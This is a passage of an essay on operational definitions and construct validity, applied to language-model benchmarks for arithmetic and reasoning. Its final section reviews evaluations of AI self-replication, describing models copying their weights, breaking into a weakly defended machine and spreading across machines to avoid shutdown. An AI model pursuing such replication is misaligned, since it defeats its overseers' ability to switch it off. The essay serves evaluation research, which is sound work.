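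Now suppose that a researcher threatens the same students with losing money, and X turns out to be unrelated to how much they sweat. The network implied a clear correlation, so the result counts against the test, but it isn't conclusive because the prediction also depended on the first law and on the experiment. The test may not measure anxiety, the law may be wrong because fear of failing and fear of poverty are separate kinds of anxiety, or the students may never have believed that they would lose any money. Cronbach and Meehl let a researcher choose among these explanations, but a researcher who changes the theory or the test has to collect new data to support the change. They were stricter with people who use tests to make decisions about others. In their view, these users should stop relying on a test after a clearly negative result until someone has resolved the conflict.

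A network can also put limits on how much of a test reflects the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so if creativity is independent of knowledge, at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the test has nothing to do with creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, which suggests that creativity accounts for between 36 and 84 percent. (Boring had not squared the correlation, and read a correlation of 60 percent as 60 percent intelligence.) The lower limit is tentative, since the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity.

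People can come to trust a successful test more than the judgements that first supported it. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions, and they would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955 they trusted the test more than the teachers. If a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that he is stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for whatever is holding back his schoolwork or misleading his teachers. They compared this to thermometers, which people first trusted because the readings roughly matched the feeling of heat, and later used to correct that feeling. But thermometers justified this trust by making other regularities more precise, such as the constant melting points of pure substances. An intelligence test needs similar successes, because disagreements with teachers no longer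 test it if its defenders can explain them all away.

### Several methods for one trait

In the 1950s psychologists also began to insist on measuring a trait in more than one way, because each method has its own faults. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning about data whose scores depended heavily on whether people tended to answer "probably true" or "certainly true", whatever the question. A second test with the same answer options would share this fault, and their scores would agree partly because of it.

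In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way to detect such faults by measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods. Suppose psychologists measure anxiety and impatience, each with both a questionnaire and ratings by friends. If the anxiety questionnaire works, its scores should correlate more strongly with the friends' ratings of anxiety than with the impatience questionnaire. If its scores instead correlate 0.20 with the friends' ratings and 0.60 with the other questionnaire, much of the score probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires, such as how readily they admit to weaknesses.

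Some psychologists thought that using several operations together would rescue operationism. *Operationism again* argues that operations can converge only if there is something apart from them to converge on. A thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37, but nobody concludes that they measure the same thing. Agreement between two measures is evidence only when there is reason to expect it if they measure the same trait, but not otherwise. Even then, agreement can mislead, as it did when Daniell and the French chemists agreed about iron.

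### Inferences and causes

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane built their accounts of validity on this idea. Both men ask whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion from a score, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score in his account.

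Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to AI. They write the argument as

M ∧ A → I,

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the conclusion that follows from both together. The assumptions are auxiliary premises, and Kane's method is to list them and look for evidence for and against each. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which computer programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015 the reported error rate fell from 28.2 to 3.57 percent. To conclude that programs would make equally few errors on other photographs, one has to assume that the benchmark's photographs are representative. Other researchers checked this by collecting a new set in the same way as the original, and the programs did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it. Their ranking stayed the same, however. ImageNet scores therefore support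 conclusions about which program is better, but not about how often a program will be wrong elsewhere. A threshold set at a fixed score relies on the kind of conclusion that failed.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues gave a simpler definition of validity in 2004. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If nothing in people corresponds to "anxiety proneness", no test of it is valid, however well the correlations fit. Borsboom also objected that few, if any, terms in psychology have a network rich enough to pick out one attribute.

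Wedgwood's clay shows how far the two approaches can differ. Hotter furnaces made the clay shrink more, so by Borsboom's definition it was a valid measure of temperature. Kane would ask whether each conclusion Wedgwood drew from the shrinkage was sound. Wedgwood could usually tell which of two firings was hotter, but his conversion to Fahrenheit was unsound. Borsboom's definition explains why the clay was worth using, but Kane's question is more useful to someone about to act on a number, because they can still draw a badly wrong conclusion from a score that has the right cause.

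According to Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Kane accepted that his approach usually still needs a network to support conclusions about a theoretical attribute. For example, it is hard to list the assumptions behind "this person is prone to anxiety" without some account of what anxiety does.

### Operational definitions as provisional tools

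The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that operational definitions let researchers start studying a new construct before anyone knows the laws that make up its network. She gives the example of implicit memory in an interview with Sutton, *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart* (2025). In a typical priming test, people see a list of words and later complete word fragments, often with words from the list that they don't remember seeing. Psychologists found conditions in which people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, and they suspected a separate kind of memory. At first they could describe it only as the kind that priming tests reveal, but this was enough to begin experiments, which could lead to other measures of it and a better description.

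Feest thinks that the early operationists mostly used definitions in this way, and that few of them believed a concept was nothing but its test. This reading fits Tolman, and also Boring, who expected to extend his definition. It fits Stevens less well, because he wrote, in a passage Verhaegh quotes, that a concept has empirical meaning only if it "stands for definite, concrete operations".

Bickhard argues in *The Tragedy of Operationalism* that operational definitions are harmful because they confuse what a concept means with how to measure something and how to test a theory. Suppose a theory says that one mental task takes one more step than another. Psychologists can test it by checking whether people take longer over the first task. The extra time is evidence of the extra step, but it isn't what "extra step" means.

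Feest could accept all of this, since a provisional definition is not supposed to give a concept's full meaning. But her defence depends on researchers later improving their definitions, and Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* gives reason to doubt that they usually do. He argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure how well a test fits its network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

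### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers who test language models have borrowed psychologists' words for abilities, such as "reasoning", but much less of their practice of checking what a test measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts answering the same set of questions about each one. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 percent came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. But 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. In total, about 59 percent of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none.

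Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also show how choosing questions for convenience can distort a score. Some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on these problems is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with larger numbers.

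These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read, and because whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of opinion. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That goes too far, because a benchmark can measure something well even if its authors never argued that it does, although without that argument nobody else has a reason to believe it.

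Freiesleben wants researchers to build a nomological network before they write any questions. He thinks Borsboom's account asks too much for now. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, and nothing that clearly corresponds to reasoning in general. He thinks Kane's account does too little to help researchers say what reasoning is. He answers Borsboom's complaint that psychologists' networks are too thin by pointing out that giving the same people dozens of tests is slow and expensive, while running another benchmark on the same models is easy.

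For reasoning, Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed for people. Its bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), and the top level is a general factor much like Boring's. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and compare scores across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the scores don't fit this pattern, either the benchmarks or the network must be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to check them properly.

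This is a theory of human minds, so it may not apply to language models. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination we would not expect from the theory. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may differ from the human one. He starts from the human one because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect what they would expect of a person who reasons well, and a benchmark that uses the word should test those expectations.

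This is a good reason to run the comparison, but it makes a failed prediction hard to interpret. Correlations among people reflect how people differ, and models differ in other ways. A larger model with more training may do better at almost everything, so its scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence rise together. Judged by the human network, this correlation would count against the benchmarks, even if each measured its ability well. Researchers could change the network to fit the models, but on Freiesleben's own account this would change the meaning of "reasoning". Someone who hears the word would then have less reason to expect of the model what they expect of a person.

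## Arithmetic in language models: a capability as a disposition

"Reasoning" is hard to test partly because people disagree about what it is. Addition is simpler. Everyone agrees on what it means to add two whole numbers, a calculator can check any answer, and the ability is harmless. Even so, it is not obvious what it means to say that a language model can add.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer". Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, except when a model could run code. Newer models do much better. In *Sketchpad* (2026), which compares models on sums and products of several lengths, GPT-6.1 Sol gets 217 of 220 problems right.

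### Capability under a stated protocol

One way to interpret such results is to define a capability as what a system can do under a stated protocol, as Jakub Hoscilowicz does in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*. Hoscilowicz points out that many incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model can fit the same outputs, and therefore makes claims only about outputs under a particular scoring rule. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose.

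With this approach, two laboratories that follow the same protocol should get similar results, and they can compare models without agreeing on how the models work. Perrier adds that regulators and safety engineers need standard measures, because they can't combine results that each research group obtained in its own way.

But the protocol has to be complete. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what evaluators should specify, including the model's version, its settings, any tools, the limits on computing, the prompts and the scoring rule. Even small differences in the scoring rule can change the scores. When the right answer was 1234, Bie and colleagues accepted "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" but rejected "1 234" because of the space.

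The definition also leaves out the pairs of numbers a model wasn't tested on, which people want to know about when they ask whether it can add. Bie and colleagues tried each model on only 100 of the more than 10¹⁹⁹ pairs of 100-digit numbers.

### Solubility and untested cases

Philosophers had already met this problem with words such as "soluble". Under an obvious operational definition, a thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever someone places it in water. Anything never placed in water then counts as soluble, because in standard logic "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and here A ("someone places it in water") is never true.

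In 1936 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered defining "soluble" as "dissolves whenever it is put in water". By that definition, a wooden match that he had completely burned the day before, and that had never been put in water, was soluble. Similarly, if "can add" means "answers correctly whenever someone asks it for a sum", a model that nobody has ever asked for a sum would count as able to add perfectly.

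Carnap's solution was to put the test condition first, in what he called a reduction sentence. For solubility, it says that if someone places x in water, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves. In symbols, with W for "someone places it in water", S for "soluble" and D for "dissolves", this is

W(x) → (S(x) ↔ D(x)).

The sentence determines whether anything put in water is soluble. It no longer implies that the burned match is soluble, but leaves the question open. Carnap accepted that a reduction sentence gives a term only part of its meaning and that scientists could extend the meaning by adding sentences for other tests.

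Adding a second test to the definition of a capability also adds an empirical claim, which could be false. Suppose one reduction sentence for "can add" covers sums written in digits and another covers sums written in words. Together they imply that any model given both tests will pass both or fail both. Bridgman's demand for evidence that two procedures measure the same thing therefore applies to them.

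Another solution is to define solubility by what would happen if an object were put in water. The match would not have dissolved, so it was insoluble. Chemists can say this because the match was made of wood and other pieces of wood don't dissolve. It is an auxiliary premise that the match would have behaved like other wood, since no test on the match itself established this.

### What it means for a model to try

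Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also define a capability conditionally. They hold, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to try. The word "reliably" excludes luck. They imagine a program that ignores its input and produces random text. It will occasionally output 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34, but it cannot add.

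The word "tried" excludes a different kind of false success. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. The condition also excludes failures that reveal little about a capability, such as refusals to answer.

For Harding and Sharadin, a model is trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. This does not assume that the model has intentions. Their test has two parts. An evaluator first changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and the answer should change. The evaluator then changes something that doesn't matter, such as replacing the plus sign with the word "plus", and the answer should stay the same. The model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails the first part. If the user had instead told it to output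 a random number between 50 and 60, it would probably fail the second.

To find out whether a model can add, evaluators would give it many sums under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and calculate the success rate for the rest. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it can add. Assuming that it never gets a sum right without trying, its ordinary score is

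P(correct) = P(tries) × P(correct, given that it tries).

Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums, tells the user to find a calculator for 700 of them, and gets 285 of the other 300 right. Its ordinary score is 28.5 percent, but it succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it try less often without changing how often it succeeds when it tries. They also advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. If all 300 attempts were at two-digit sums, the 95 percent would not measure how well the model adds longer numbers.

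Their test can misclassify ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model does add, but sometimes makes random errors when it carries. If an evaluator rewords a long sum, the model may make an error in a different place and give a different wrong answer. It then fails the second part of the test, so the evaluator discards the mistake as a non-attempt, which raises the model's success rate.

Bie and colleagues found a better way to recognize such mistakes. They looked for two errors in long addition. One is shifting a number sideways before adding. The other is carrying when a column adds up to 9, or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers and 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's. A good explanation of such answers is that the model was adding, even if its answer changes when the question is reworded. Harding and Sharadin could accept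 this evidence, because they offer their test as only one way of finding what best explains an output.

A harder case is a model trained so well that no prompt can get it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment under which a model can do X if it would do X by trying to do something else that it is likely enough to do. For example, a model that declines every sum might still fill in the total at the bottom of a shop receipt.

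### Prompts, tokenizers and tools

A verdict also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. They treat everything else, including prompts and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model processes), as background conditions that evaluators may vary. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model can add, so it is much harder to show that it can't.

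A tokenizer can affect a model's arithmetic by splitting numbers in awkward places. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. People group digits from the right, which keeps the units, thousands and millions of two numbers lined up. GPT-5's tokenizer also works from the left, and Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. They also report that Singh and Strouse (2024) improved GPT-4's arithmetic by using separators to force grouping from the right. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the separators gave GPT-4 better conditions for using a capability it already had.

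The choice of prompt made less difference in this case. Bie and colleagues tried several others, and none significantly improved accuracy. They argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on the wording of a clear question. Harding and Sharadin would let evaluators choose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance. They rule out prompts that give away the answer, since a model that repeats it isn't trying to add.

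Tools make it harder to say what a model can do. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers, and it did far better on long ones. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. If we treat access to code as only a background condition, then Gemini can add 100-digit numbers, but so can almost any model that can copy two numbers into a calculator.

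Harding and Sharadin reply that the boundary of a model is largely a convention, which evaluators should choose to suit their purpose. Anything evaluators keep the same in every test may count as part of the model, and adding a complicated enough set of tools makes a new model. This seems right, since an evaluator should include the tools an attacker would have when estimating what an attacker could do, but leave them out when studying what the model learned from its training.

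### Success as a function of the problem

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want more than a yes or no. To measure how fragile a glass is, an engineer finds out how likely it is to break at different forces. They propose to measure capabilities in the same way, by estimating

p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour of interest, π stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ for the properties of the system. An evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π, and records how often v happens.

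They distinguish task demands, which make success harder or easier, from incentives, which change how inclined a system is to do something. The number of digits in a sum is a demand. A user's moral justification for a harmful request is an incentive, as is a hint in the prompt that someone is watching. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, incentives mostly affect whether a model tries, and demands affect whether it succeeds. Evaluators may need to measure both capabilities and propensities, since *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports better predictions of performance when researchers included propensities. The two can be hard to separate, because a very long sum is more demanding but might also make a model more likely to give an estimate.

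Voudouris and colleagues object to average scores because an average does not show which demands caused the failures. They compare using one to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5, the percentage that reacted. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different collection of objects would give a different number, and nobody could extend the scale to hotter drinks.

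Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps in an arithmetic problem, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. Evaluators would have to measure these features before testing the model and without using its answers. Otherwise "difficult" would mean only "what models get wrong", and could not explain their errors. The result would be a curve or surface showing how success changes with each feature, or a summary of it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. They offered this only as an illustration of the method and did not carry it out.

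An average can hide information. In an invented example, two models take a test with the same number of sums at each of five lengths.

| Digits in each number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

Model A would be fine for adding up prices in a shop, while Model B would get one in five two-digit sums wrong. Only Model B has any chance of getting a ten-digit sum right. If the test had stopped at six digits, Model A would have averaged 100 percent and Model B 70 percent.

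Real models differ in similar ways, though less neatly. In *Sketchpad*, Gemma 4 31B gets 156 of the 220 problems right and GLM-5.3 gets 152. Gemma does better on sums (63 of 100, against GLM's 54), and GLM does better on products (98 of 120, against Gemma's 93). The gap is widest on products of the second-longest numbers, where GLM gets 16 of 20 and Gemma gets 9, but on products of the longest numbers Gemma gets 5 and GLM gets 2. Some of these differences could be chance, because there are only 20 problems at each length.

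An average also depends on the mix of problems. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplications, almost half of them with two-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent right overall, but only 26.5 percent when both numbers had three digits. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B scored slightly higher overall, at 60.8 percent, and made different mistakes. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7 percent of the time. For the smaller model the figure was 69.5 percent, and chance would give about 44 percent.

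Bolton and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. The model often fails at multiplication if v is an exactly correct answer, but it may do very well if v is any answer within 5 percent of the correct one. The response function therefore depends on what counts as success, as a benchmark does.

### Choosing which demands to vary

Bie and colleagues provide a real example of the kind of demand that Voudouris and colleagues have in mind. About one column in five of a random sum is a "close carry", where a model might carry wrongly because the column adds up to 9 or 10. If a model makes an error at each close carry with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n of them is

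(1 − p)ⁿ.

A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries. With p at 2 percent, the model would handle all of them correctly 74 percent of the time. This formula often came close to the pattern of carrying errors that Bie and colleagues observed, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models, however, were less likely to make an error at the last close carry than the formula predicts. An evaluator can count the close carries in a sum before testing any model on it, so this measure of difficulty does not depend on which sums models fail.

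The number of digits is a less reliable guide. Because of its tokenizer, GPT-5 tends to do better on 51-digit sums than on 50-digit ones. Evaluators might also miss an important demand. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), researchers had an AI agent write a procedure for addition directly into the parameters of two small Qwen models. The agent could run the models only on numbers up to 12 digits long, but in all ten official sessions the resulting model answered every test sum correctly. The tests used 100 random sums at each length up to 30 digits.

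The reports on all ten sessions describe a weakness that an evaluator who varied only the length of the numbers would probably miss. Depending on the session, a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each add up to 9 can cause an error. The sum 1,234,567 + 8,765,433 has six such columns in a row, and the carry from the last column has to pass through all of them to give 10,000,000. A run of five appears in only about one in 4,000 random sums of 30-digit numbers, so a curve of success against length would be flat at 100 percent, and the extrapolation from 12 digits to 30 would appear successful.

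This matters for the most ambitious use that Voudouris and colleagues propose. When a test would be too dangerous to run, they suggest measuring how a model responds to the same demands in harmless tasks and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Wedgwood extrapolated in this way from two firings of clay. Voudouris and colleagues recognize that the main scientific challenge is finding demands that harmless and dangerous tasks really share.

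### Jo and Wilson's four theories

Evaluators also have to decide how to turn a set of answers into a claim about capability. In *Position*, Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson scored the same seven small models under four theories of what a capability is. The eight tasks included choosing which word rhymes with another and deciding which of two sentences is sarcastic, but none involved arithmetic. Jo and Wilson used 20 versions of each question to allow for the effects of wording.

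The simplest theory treats capability as average accuracy. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each model an ability θ and sets the probability of a correct answer at

σ(aθ − b),

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The third theory divides capability into skills and assumes that a model needs every relevant skill to answer a question. Jo and Wilson illustrate it with 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. The fourth also lets one skill depend on another.

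The first two theories ranked the models in much the same order but could give different estimates of how good a model was. One Qwen model was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and at spotting sarcasm, yet its estimated ability was higher for sorting words because those questions were harder. The third and fourth theories, which used skills, differed more sharply. Under the third, a model that recommended films badly had to be weak at social reasoning. The fourth allowed that it might lack general knowledge instead, and gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers.

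Wording also affected accuracy. Accuracy on the original questions was sometimes as much as 15 percentage points above or below the average across reworded versions. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while two other models scored above theirs. In a judgement task about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one on the original questions but lost to it on the reworded ones. The shifts were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which were tested in a smaller trial.

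Averaging over wordings helps only if their effects cancel out across the versions that people would naturally use. Nobody knows how common each version is, so the assumption that the effects cancel out is another auxiliary premise. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory, but do not claim that any one theory is correct.

### What remains of operational definition

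All of these accounts still rely on operations that Bridgman would have recognized. Harding and Sharadin begin with a procedure for producing questions and marking answers, and Voudouris and colleagues count digits, steps and correct answers. But they also make claims that these operations can't establish by themselves, about which features make a sum hard, whether an output was an attempt, and where the model ends and its tools begin.

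A strict operationalist could adopt the better procedures and define the capability as the resulting curve, which would be more informative than an average. But the altered Qwen models would then have a perfect capability for adding random numbers of up to 30 digits, and an error on 1,234,567 + 8,765,433 would concern some other capability. Anyone who relied on such a model for bookkeeping would rightly call the error a fault in its addition, because "addition" covers every pair of numbers, including those no test contained. The newer accounts therefore fit moderate operationalism much better than the strict form.

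Arithmetic is an unusually easy case for this approach, because one rule gives the correct answer to every sum and anyone can count digits and carries. For cyberattacks, Voudouris and colleagues suggest demands such as how many weaknesses an attacker must link together, how novel they are, and how much specialist knowledge the attack requires. They admit that nobody yet knows which features of such tasks make them hard for a model. Evaluators can still plot success against these features, but they have much less reason to trust the curve beyond the tasks they tested.

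## Self-replication: two tests that give different verdicts

In self-replication, an AI model makes a working copy of itself. Developers and governments worry about this capability because switching off one machine would not stop a model that had spread to others. Testers have to decide how much of the job to do for the model. For example, the copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and such computers cost money and belong to someone, so testers must choose whether to provide one.

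In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two freely available models could replicate themselves. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a different test, RepliBench, and concluded that even the best models would probably fail to do so outside the laboratory.

### The Fudan study

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, or weights. The researchers could not have used a closed model such as OpenAI's o1, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, because any "copy" would stop working when OpenAI shut those servers down.

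The researchers connected each model to a program, known as scaffolding, that let it run commands on a computer. At every step, the scaffolding prompted the model to list the information it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead. The researchers told the model to replicate itself on the same computer and gave no further help. The model started in a folder that held its weights, its scaffolding and scripts for starting both. The computer had enough processors to run two copies at once.

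A trial succeeded if the model created a second system that had the same functions, was separate from the original, and kept running. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. In three of its trials, Llama produced no workable plan. It sometimes started a dummy program in place of the copy's language model. In another failed trial, the system shut down its own language model while trying to resolve a conflict between programs.

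OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported the lowest level of risk. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) suggested that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities, but could not confirm this because the companies had published too little about their scaffolding. The companies also used different tasks. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and both companies asked their models to install a small open-weight model instead of a copy of themselves.

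The follow-up tested 32 systems, and 11 of them replicated at least once in ten trials. The smallest had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a mid-range personal computer. This time the copy had to go onto a second, simulated machine, which the model had to get by logging in to a service. But the instructions included the service's address and login details, and the definition of self-replication covered only copying to a device that the system "has access to". A tester checked each copy by sending it a greeting and waiting for a reply. A reply shows that the copy is running. The further claim that the copy can do everything the original could is an auxiliary premise, though a reasonable one if the files are identical.

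### RepliBench

RepliBench divides replication into four kinds of ability: obtaining computing power and the money for it, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on a new computer, and keeping it running there. Its 20 families of tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying cloud computing time. AISI scores each task separately, and no task requires a model to go through the whole process.

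AISI's first results also looked alarming. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that on 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a measure called pass@10. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there.

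AISI nevertheless considered models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a real replicator would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the parts and the whole can be. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@10 is

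1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

A pass@10 of 50 percent therefore needs a p of only about 7 percent. If replication takes four such tasks in a row, a model that gets ten attempts at each will complete all four about 6 percent of the time. If a single failure would expose the model, it has to succeed on the first attempt at every task, and the chance of that is about one in 50,000. Both figures follow from the same scores, and which one is relevant depends on whether anybody is watching for failed attempts.

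### Results from 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process, including breaking into the second computer. They told the model which machine to attack. That machine ran a website with one fairly simple security flaw and no other defences, and it had processors suitable for running the model. The model had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, transfer the files and start a copy that answered questions.

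Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9 of 47 attempts, or 19 percent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of its attempts. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. Closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B's. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 33 percent.

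These runs also show why testing each ability separately can mislead. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of its 47 attempts, but in half of those 30, the second agent it was supposed to start to do the copying never started. A benchmark that tested breaking in and copying as separate tasks would have missed this failure, because it happened between the two. Three versions of Claude Opus, released between May 2025 and February 2026, all gained full control in at least 97 percent of their attempts. A test of breaking in alone would have shown no progress, even though their success at the whole task rose from 6 to 16 to 81 percent.

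In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic examined self-replication on cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can carry out many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their usual rate, Zhou and Freeman expected them to reach the same level by the end of 2026, and thought models that spread across smart ovens and television boxes might be possible soon afterwards.

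The tests were easier than real self-replication would be, and according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), they left out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran on other hardware, so the experiments do not show self-replication. This is a serious objection to calling the experiments a demonstration. Zhou and Freeman argue that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point, but a controlling model on another computer is a central point. The objection applies less to their forecast, which concerns what small models will soon be able to do without such help.

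### One capability or two

The table shows how the testers divided the work.

| Test | What the testers supplied | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Weights, scaffolding, start-up scripts, a computer with room for two copies | Work out how to start a second copy |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | The same files, and login details for a second machine | Log in, transfer the files, install missing software, start the copy |
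| RepliBench | Simplified conditions and a separate start for each task | Obtain money, computing power and weights; install a model; keep it running |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | The files, and the address of a poorly defended machine with suitable processors | Break in, transfer the files, start the copy |

Bridgman would have let the Fudan test and RepliBench share the name "self-replication" only if they gave the same results wherever both apply. They overlap at one step, installing a working model on a computer, and the published results for that step seem to conflict. Qwen 2.5 nearly always succeeded at it in 2024, yet AISI found that the best models of 2025 had trouble with it. It is more likely that the tasks differed in difficulty than that the newer models were worse, since the Fudan researchers had left start-up scripts in the model's folder. To settle this, someone would have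 to give both tests to the same open-weight models.

Until then, Bridgman's rule is a reason to use two names, perhaps "starting a copy on a prepared machine" for the Fudan test and "skills for spreading across the internet" for RepliBench. Hempel's worry about endless concepts applies here too, because the 2025 follow-up would need a third name and Palisade's test a fourth. More names would not help a government decide whether to worry, because it needs to know which of these tests includes the obstacles a model would meet in the situation the government fears.

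### How a threat model chooses between the tests

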